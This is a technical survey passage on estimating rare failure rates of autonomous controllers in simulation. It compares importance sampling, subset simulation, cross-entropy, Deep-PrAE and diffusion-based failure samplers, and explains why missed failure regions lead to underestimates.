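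For a single controller, a direct test is simpler than DEPLOY-RL's boundary search and gives a stronger guarantee. The tester simulates the controller under 152 conditions drawn from the operating distribution, the same number of simulations as the search uses, and approves it if it fails in at most two. A controller with a failure rate above 5% then has less than a 2% chance of approval, whatever population it came from, while one with a 1% failure rate has an 80% chance. The paper doesn't compare DEPLOY-RL with this test. The boundary search is still useful for repairs because it shows the designer which combinations of noise and delay cause the failures.

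## Estimating rare failures that lie in separate regions

A direct test with 152 runs can show that a controller fails in fewer than 5% of conditions. A test of that size can't check a limit of one failure in a million, because it will almost never contain a failure whether or not the controller meets the limit. Testers therefore sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road and correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. The correction is exact on average, but a single estimate can be several times too low if the failures lie in separate regions and the sample misses one of them.

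### What plain sampling costs

If each run fails with probability p, n independent runs contain about np failures. An estimate of p based on k failures has a standard error of about 1/√k of its value, so a 10% standard error requires about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million runs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the estimate becomes useless if the number of runs grows much more slowly than 1/p.

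Some researchers have run very large numbers of simulations to obtain reference data. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) reports 707 million simulations of one intersection scenario, which produced 1,028 collisions. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) reports two billion simulated landings of a simple lunar lander, which missed its pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. Simulating these landings on a single processor core would have taken 520 days.

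### Importance sampling and dominating points

In importance sampling, the tester draws the operating conditions x from a distribution q that produces failures more often than the real distribution p. Each failing run then counts as its likelihood ratio, L(x) = p(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. If ice covers 0.1% of real roads and 10% of test roads, a crash on ice counts as 0.01 of a crash. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. It is right on average because q cancels:

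∫ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) dx = ∫ p(x) dx, both taken over the failing conditions.

This requires q to be positive wherever a failure is possible. The ideal q is the real distribution restricted to the failing conditions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so the estimate would have no error, but the tester would have to know the failure region in advance.

Suppose the parameters follow independent standard normal distributions, so conditions become less likely with distance from the origin. An obvious choice is to centre q on a, the most likely failing point. A failing run at x then has the weight

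L(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) · exp(−a·(x − a)).

The plane through a, perpendicular to the line from the origin to a, divides the space in two. Failures beyond this plane have positive a·(x − a), so their weights are at most exp(−|a|²/2), which is small. Failures on the near side can have very large weights, and a few such runs would dominate the estimate.

Dominating points solve this by dividing the failure region into parts, with each point being the most likely failure in its part. They form a minimal set of failing points such that every failure lies beyond the plane through at least one of them. Arief and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the distribution and the failure region, sampling from a mixture of normal distributions centred on all the dominating points requires a number of runs that grows only polynomially in log(1/p).

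### A missed region that leaves no trace

Suppose the braking car's distance sensor has an error that stays constant during each run and varies across runs. Measured in standard deviations, the error follows a standard normal distribution. If it is above 4, the obstacle seems so far away that the car brakes too late. If it is below −3.6, the network treats the reading as a fault, ignores it and never brakes. These events have probabilities of 0.000032 and 0.000159, so the failure rate is 0.00019.

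A tester who knows only about the late braking would centre q on 4. The weight of a failing run is then exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.0003 at an error of 4 and 5.3 billion at −3.6. But only one draw in 68 trillion falls below −3.6, so in practice the tester never sees a weight that large. The table shows typical results from 10,000 runs.

| Sampling distribution | Typical estimate | Standard error, as a share of the estimate |
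|---|---|---|
| The real one | 0.0002, from about two failures | about 70% |
| Centred on 4 | 0.000032 | 2% |
| Half centred on 4, half on −3.6 | 0.00019 | 2.5% |

The second estimate is a sixth of the true value, but it has the smallest standard error of the three because the tester computes that error from the spread of the observed weights, which are all small. With a million runs, the estimate would stay the same and its reported error would shrink to 0.2%. The mixture in the last row covers both dominating points and gives the correct estimate. Plain sampling would need about 8 million runs for the same precision.

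Arief and colleagues prove the general result for failures above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. If the tester samples only around γ, the ratio of the true variance to the squared failure rate grows exponentially with γ. With high probability, the ratio computed from the sample grows only polynomially, so the tester cannot use it to detect the problem.

### Robustness as a ladder

The tester rarely knows the dominating points of a black-box system, so the usual methods look for failures step by step. Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, uses STL robustness for the steps. With robustness ρ and falling thresholds r₁ > r₂ > … > r_K > 0, the failure rate is a product of much larger probabilities:

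P(ρ ≤ 0) = P(ρ ≤ r₁) · P(ρ ≤ r₂ | ρ ≤ r₁) · … · P(ρ ≤ 0 | ρ ≤ r_K).

The tester estimates the factors one after another:

1. Draw 1,000 conditions from the real distribution and simulate them.
2. Set r₁ so that a tenth of the runs score at or below it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving conditions and change the copies at random. Reject any change that lifts the score above r₁, and accept the others by a rule that preserves the real distribution below r₁.
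4. Choose r₂ from the new scores in the same way, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.

*SCARCE* (2026), which adapts subset simulation to learned representations, gives a tenth as the typical share of samples kept at each level. At that share, estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes six levels and roughly 6,000 runs. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to reach the same precision.

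The method works well only if robustness falls gradually on the way to a failure. The engine controller whose passing runs all scored 0.028 has no intermediate levels to use. When failures lie in separate regions, the scores may fall gradually towards one region but not towards another. Suppose the braking car's final gap shrinks steadily as the sensor error rises towards 4, but stays normal for negative errors until the network starts to ignore readings at −3.6. There is an 85% chance that the first 1,000 draws include no error below −3.6. The thresholds then lead only to the late-braking failures, and the estimate comes out near 0.00003. If the first draws do include an error below −3.6, copies of that run soon make up most of the sample, and the estimate is usually near 0.001. Hardly any single estimate is close to the true probability, although the average over many repetitions is about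 right.

The cross-entropy method uses similar levels but adjusts a sampling distribution instead of copying runs. It draws a batch, keeps the lowest-scoring runs, fits the distribution to them with likelihood-ratio weights, and draws the next batch from the fitted distribution. When the threshold reaches zero, it estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. A single narrow bell curve can cover only one of two distant failure regions, while a mixture can cover both, but only if the early batches contain low-scoring runs from both regions.

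Arief and colleagues show that both methods fail on a two-parameter problem with two dominating points. Cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one of the points and gave estimates about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error stayed below 5% in all but the most extreme setting. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but a tester seldom knows how many curves to use.

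Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, build on an improved cross-entropy method that replaces the hard threshold with a smooth one, so that every run in a batch contributes to the fit. They start with about 20 mixture components and use a penalty to remove redundant ones. They also mix in a heavy-tailed distribution, which sends some draws far from the centre, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. They report more accurate and more stable estimates than the earlier method gives. Together, these changes make the search less likely to miss a failure region but don't rule this out.

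### Deep-PrAE

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, is Arief and colleagues' answer to undetected underestimates. It estimates an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. The first stage learns a region that contains every failure:

1. Collect passing and failing runs with any rare-event sampler, such as the cross-entropy method.
2. For each passing run, mark the box between the mildest condition and that run as free of failures. The union of these boxes is the cleared region.
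3. Train a ReLU network to separate failing from passing conditions. Lower its threshold until everything it labels as passing lies inside the cleared region.

The learned failure region may include some passing conditions, but it leaves out no failure. The second stage estimates the probability of this region:

1. Find the most likely point in the region and cut away everything beyond its plane. Repeat with what remains until nothing is left.
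2. Draw conditions from an equal mixture of bell curves centred on these points, and add up the likelihood ratios of the draws that fall in the learned region.

Each search for the next point can be written as a mixed-integer optimisation because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The second stage needs no simulations, since the network's output determines whether a draw counts. The tester could use everything outside the boxes instead of the network, but that region has a jagged boundary with far too many dominating points.

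The second step of the first stage depends on orthogonal monotonicity, the multi-parameter form of monotone failure, because a pass clears its whole box only under that assumption. With the original braking network, a pass at a friction of 0.3 would wrongly clear the faulty band. The learned region would then omit the crashes in that band, and the upper bound could be too low. The theorem on the mixture's efficiency also assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which keeps the failure region from being vanishingly thin around its most likely point.

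Monotone failures can still lie in separate regions. The sensor error causes failures on both sides of zero. On each side, if one error causes a failure, every larger error does too, so the tester can treat the sides separately.

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The lead car's acceleration depends on 15 normally distributed numbers, one for every 4 seconds, and a run fails if the cars collide. Each method used 10,000 samples, and plain sampling found no crashes. In one setting, Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the version without a network, and its relative error was about a third as large. Cross-entropy with one normal distribution and splitting both gave stable estimates that appear to be too low. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and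 about 400 seconds with Deep-PrAE, compared with 3.7 months with plain sampling.

These figures come from a hand-written controller whose failures were close to monotone. The true crash rate is unknown, so the experiment shows that the bounds are consistent with one another but can't confirm that they contain that rate. The bounds did contain the true value in the two-parameter problem, where it was known.

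### Looking for a space where failures are monotone

For systems without monotone failures, Arief and colleagues suggest training a map from the operating conditions to learned coordinates, called a latent space, in which failures are monotone. They leave this to future work, and later methods have adopted only parts of the idea. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses an invertible network to map simulation outcomes to a simpler distribution and looks for failures there. In an example with two failure regions, an ordinary sampling distribution put many draws in the unlikely gap between them, while the distribution built in the latent space followed the regions more closely. Sampling in the latent space improves efficiency but doesn't make failures monotone.

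*SCARCE* comes closer. It measures how near each run lies to the known failures in the latent space and uses this distance to define the levels of subset simulation. It requires the share of failures to rise from each level to the next. This is weaker than orthogonal monotonicity, because a level with more failures can still contain passing runs, and some failures can lie outside it. One passing run therefore doesn't show that any other run would pass, and Deep-PrAE's guarantee doesn't carry over.

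The proposal is also circular, because a map learns where to put failures from the failures in its training data. If those data contain no crash from a narrow band, the map will probably place the band among the passing conditions, and the tester will have no reason to doubt it.

### Generative failure samplers

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in many small steps. It can represent several separate regions even if their number isn't specified. Delecki and colleagues use one in diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) to generate disturbances such as sensor noise. The model takes a desired robustness as an input. In each round, it generates disturbances for robustness values between the current threshold and failure, and the simulator computes the actual robustness of each run. The threshold then drops to the 30th or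 50th percentile of the computed values, and the model trains on the runs below the old or new threshold, depending on the version.

Delecki and colleagues compared the generated failures with 1,000 real failures found by plain sampling, and measured coverage as the share of real failures that had a generated failure close by. On the lunar lander, with 100,000 training runs, DiFS covered 88% of the real failures, and 67% of the runs it generated failed. Cross-entropy with two Gaussians found no failures. Adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards likely failures, produced failures in 91% of runs but covered only 3% of the real ones, because it kept producing the same kind of failure.

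Wang and colleagues extended the method to varying initial positions and speeds. Their car crosses an intersection while another car arrives from one of four directions. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for the diffusion model and the second for cross-entropy.

| Other car comes from | Real collisions per million runs | Generated runs that collide (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
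| South | 1.5 | 21.3 / 0 | 80 / none |
| West | 22 | 0.9 / 0.7 | 43 / 24 |
| East | 92 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 78 / 38 |
| North | 757 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 90 / 48 |

The diffusion model had the better coverage in every scenario, but for cars from the west it still missed more than half of the real failures. The researchers know this only because they simulated 50 million plain runs of that scenario. A tester with a new system has no such reference and can't tell whether the coverage is 90% or 43%.

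*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the samplers add noise to the position that the truck perceives. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which on its own supports an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 further runs and DiFS in 3%. The DiFS collisions were more varied and involved much likelier noise. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck could not have braked in time, and the paper attributes the other five to the planner.

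DIFFTILT, from Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, trains a diffusion model once on ordinary runs and then steers it towards failures of any requirement. A second network predicts a score S that is high when robustness is low, and the sampler multiplies the probability of each run by exp(βS). The paper proves that this raises the share of failures exactly when exp(βS) is larger on average for failures than for passes. If every failure scores at least m higher than every pass, a failure rate p rises to at least

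1 / (1 + exp(−βm) · (1 − p)/p).

With p = 10⁻⁶, m = 1 and β = 20, that is 99.8%. But the theorem covers only the total share of failures across all regions. If S is 1 higher in one failure region than in another, the same β weights the first 485 million times as heavily, and the sampler will practically never visit the second.

On the benchmark in which five cars must stay more than 7.5 apart, DIFFTILT succeeded in all ten trials after 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 111 for FReaK. It had first trained on 4,000 runs, which it can reuse for other requirements on the same model. It failed in every trial on two gear-change requirements, where robustness is flat and so can't guide the search.

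### Bounds that survive a missed region

None of these generative samplers bounds the failure rate. A tester can, however, use the regions they find to build a sampling distribution for a method that does. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from a suspected failure region and the rest from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), wherever the failures lie. With N runs, the failure rate is at most

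Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

with probability at least 1 − β, where Z̄ is the average weighted failure and V its sample variance. The bound needs no monotonicity and holds even if the suspected region misses some failures.

In the quadrotor test, the STL requirement was that the height reach at least 0.92 m within the first second and stay at or above that level, without ever exceeding 1.5 m. The learned failure region missed some of the failures, but a million runs still gave a valid upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%.

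The gain disappears for very rare failures. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 8.6/N, while N runs from the real distribution without a failure give a bound of about 3/N. If half the runs in the sensor example are drawn from around 4 and half from the real distribution, the bound from 10,000 runs can't fall below 0.0017, nine times the true rate. However, the mixture makes a missed region easier to notice. There is a 55% chance that at least one run falls below −3.6, and each such run adds 0.0002 to an estimate that would otherwise be 0.00003.

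No choice of sampler removes this limit without an assumption about the failures. Suppose the operating conditions are divided into a million equally likely cells, and the car fails in exactly one of them, chosen at random. Ten thousand runs visit at most 1% of the cells, so they miss the failing one with probability at least 99%, whichever cells the sampler picks. With 10,000 failure-free runs from the real distribution, a tester can certify a failure rate of at most about 0.03%. Certifying a lower rate from the same number of runs requires a further assumption, such as monotone failures, a slope limit or a model of the scores, and the certificate should state it.
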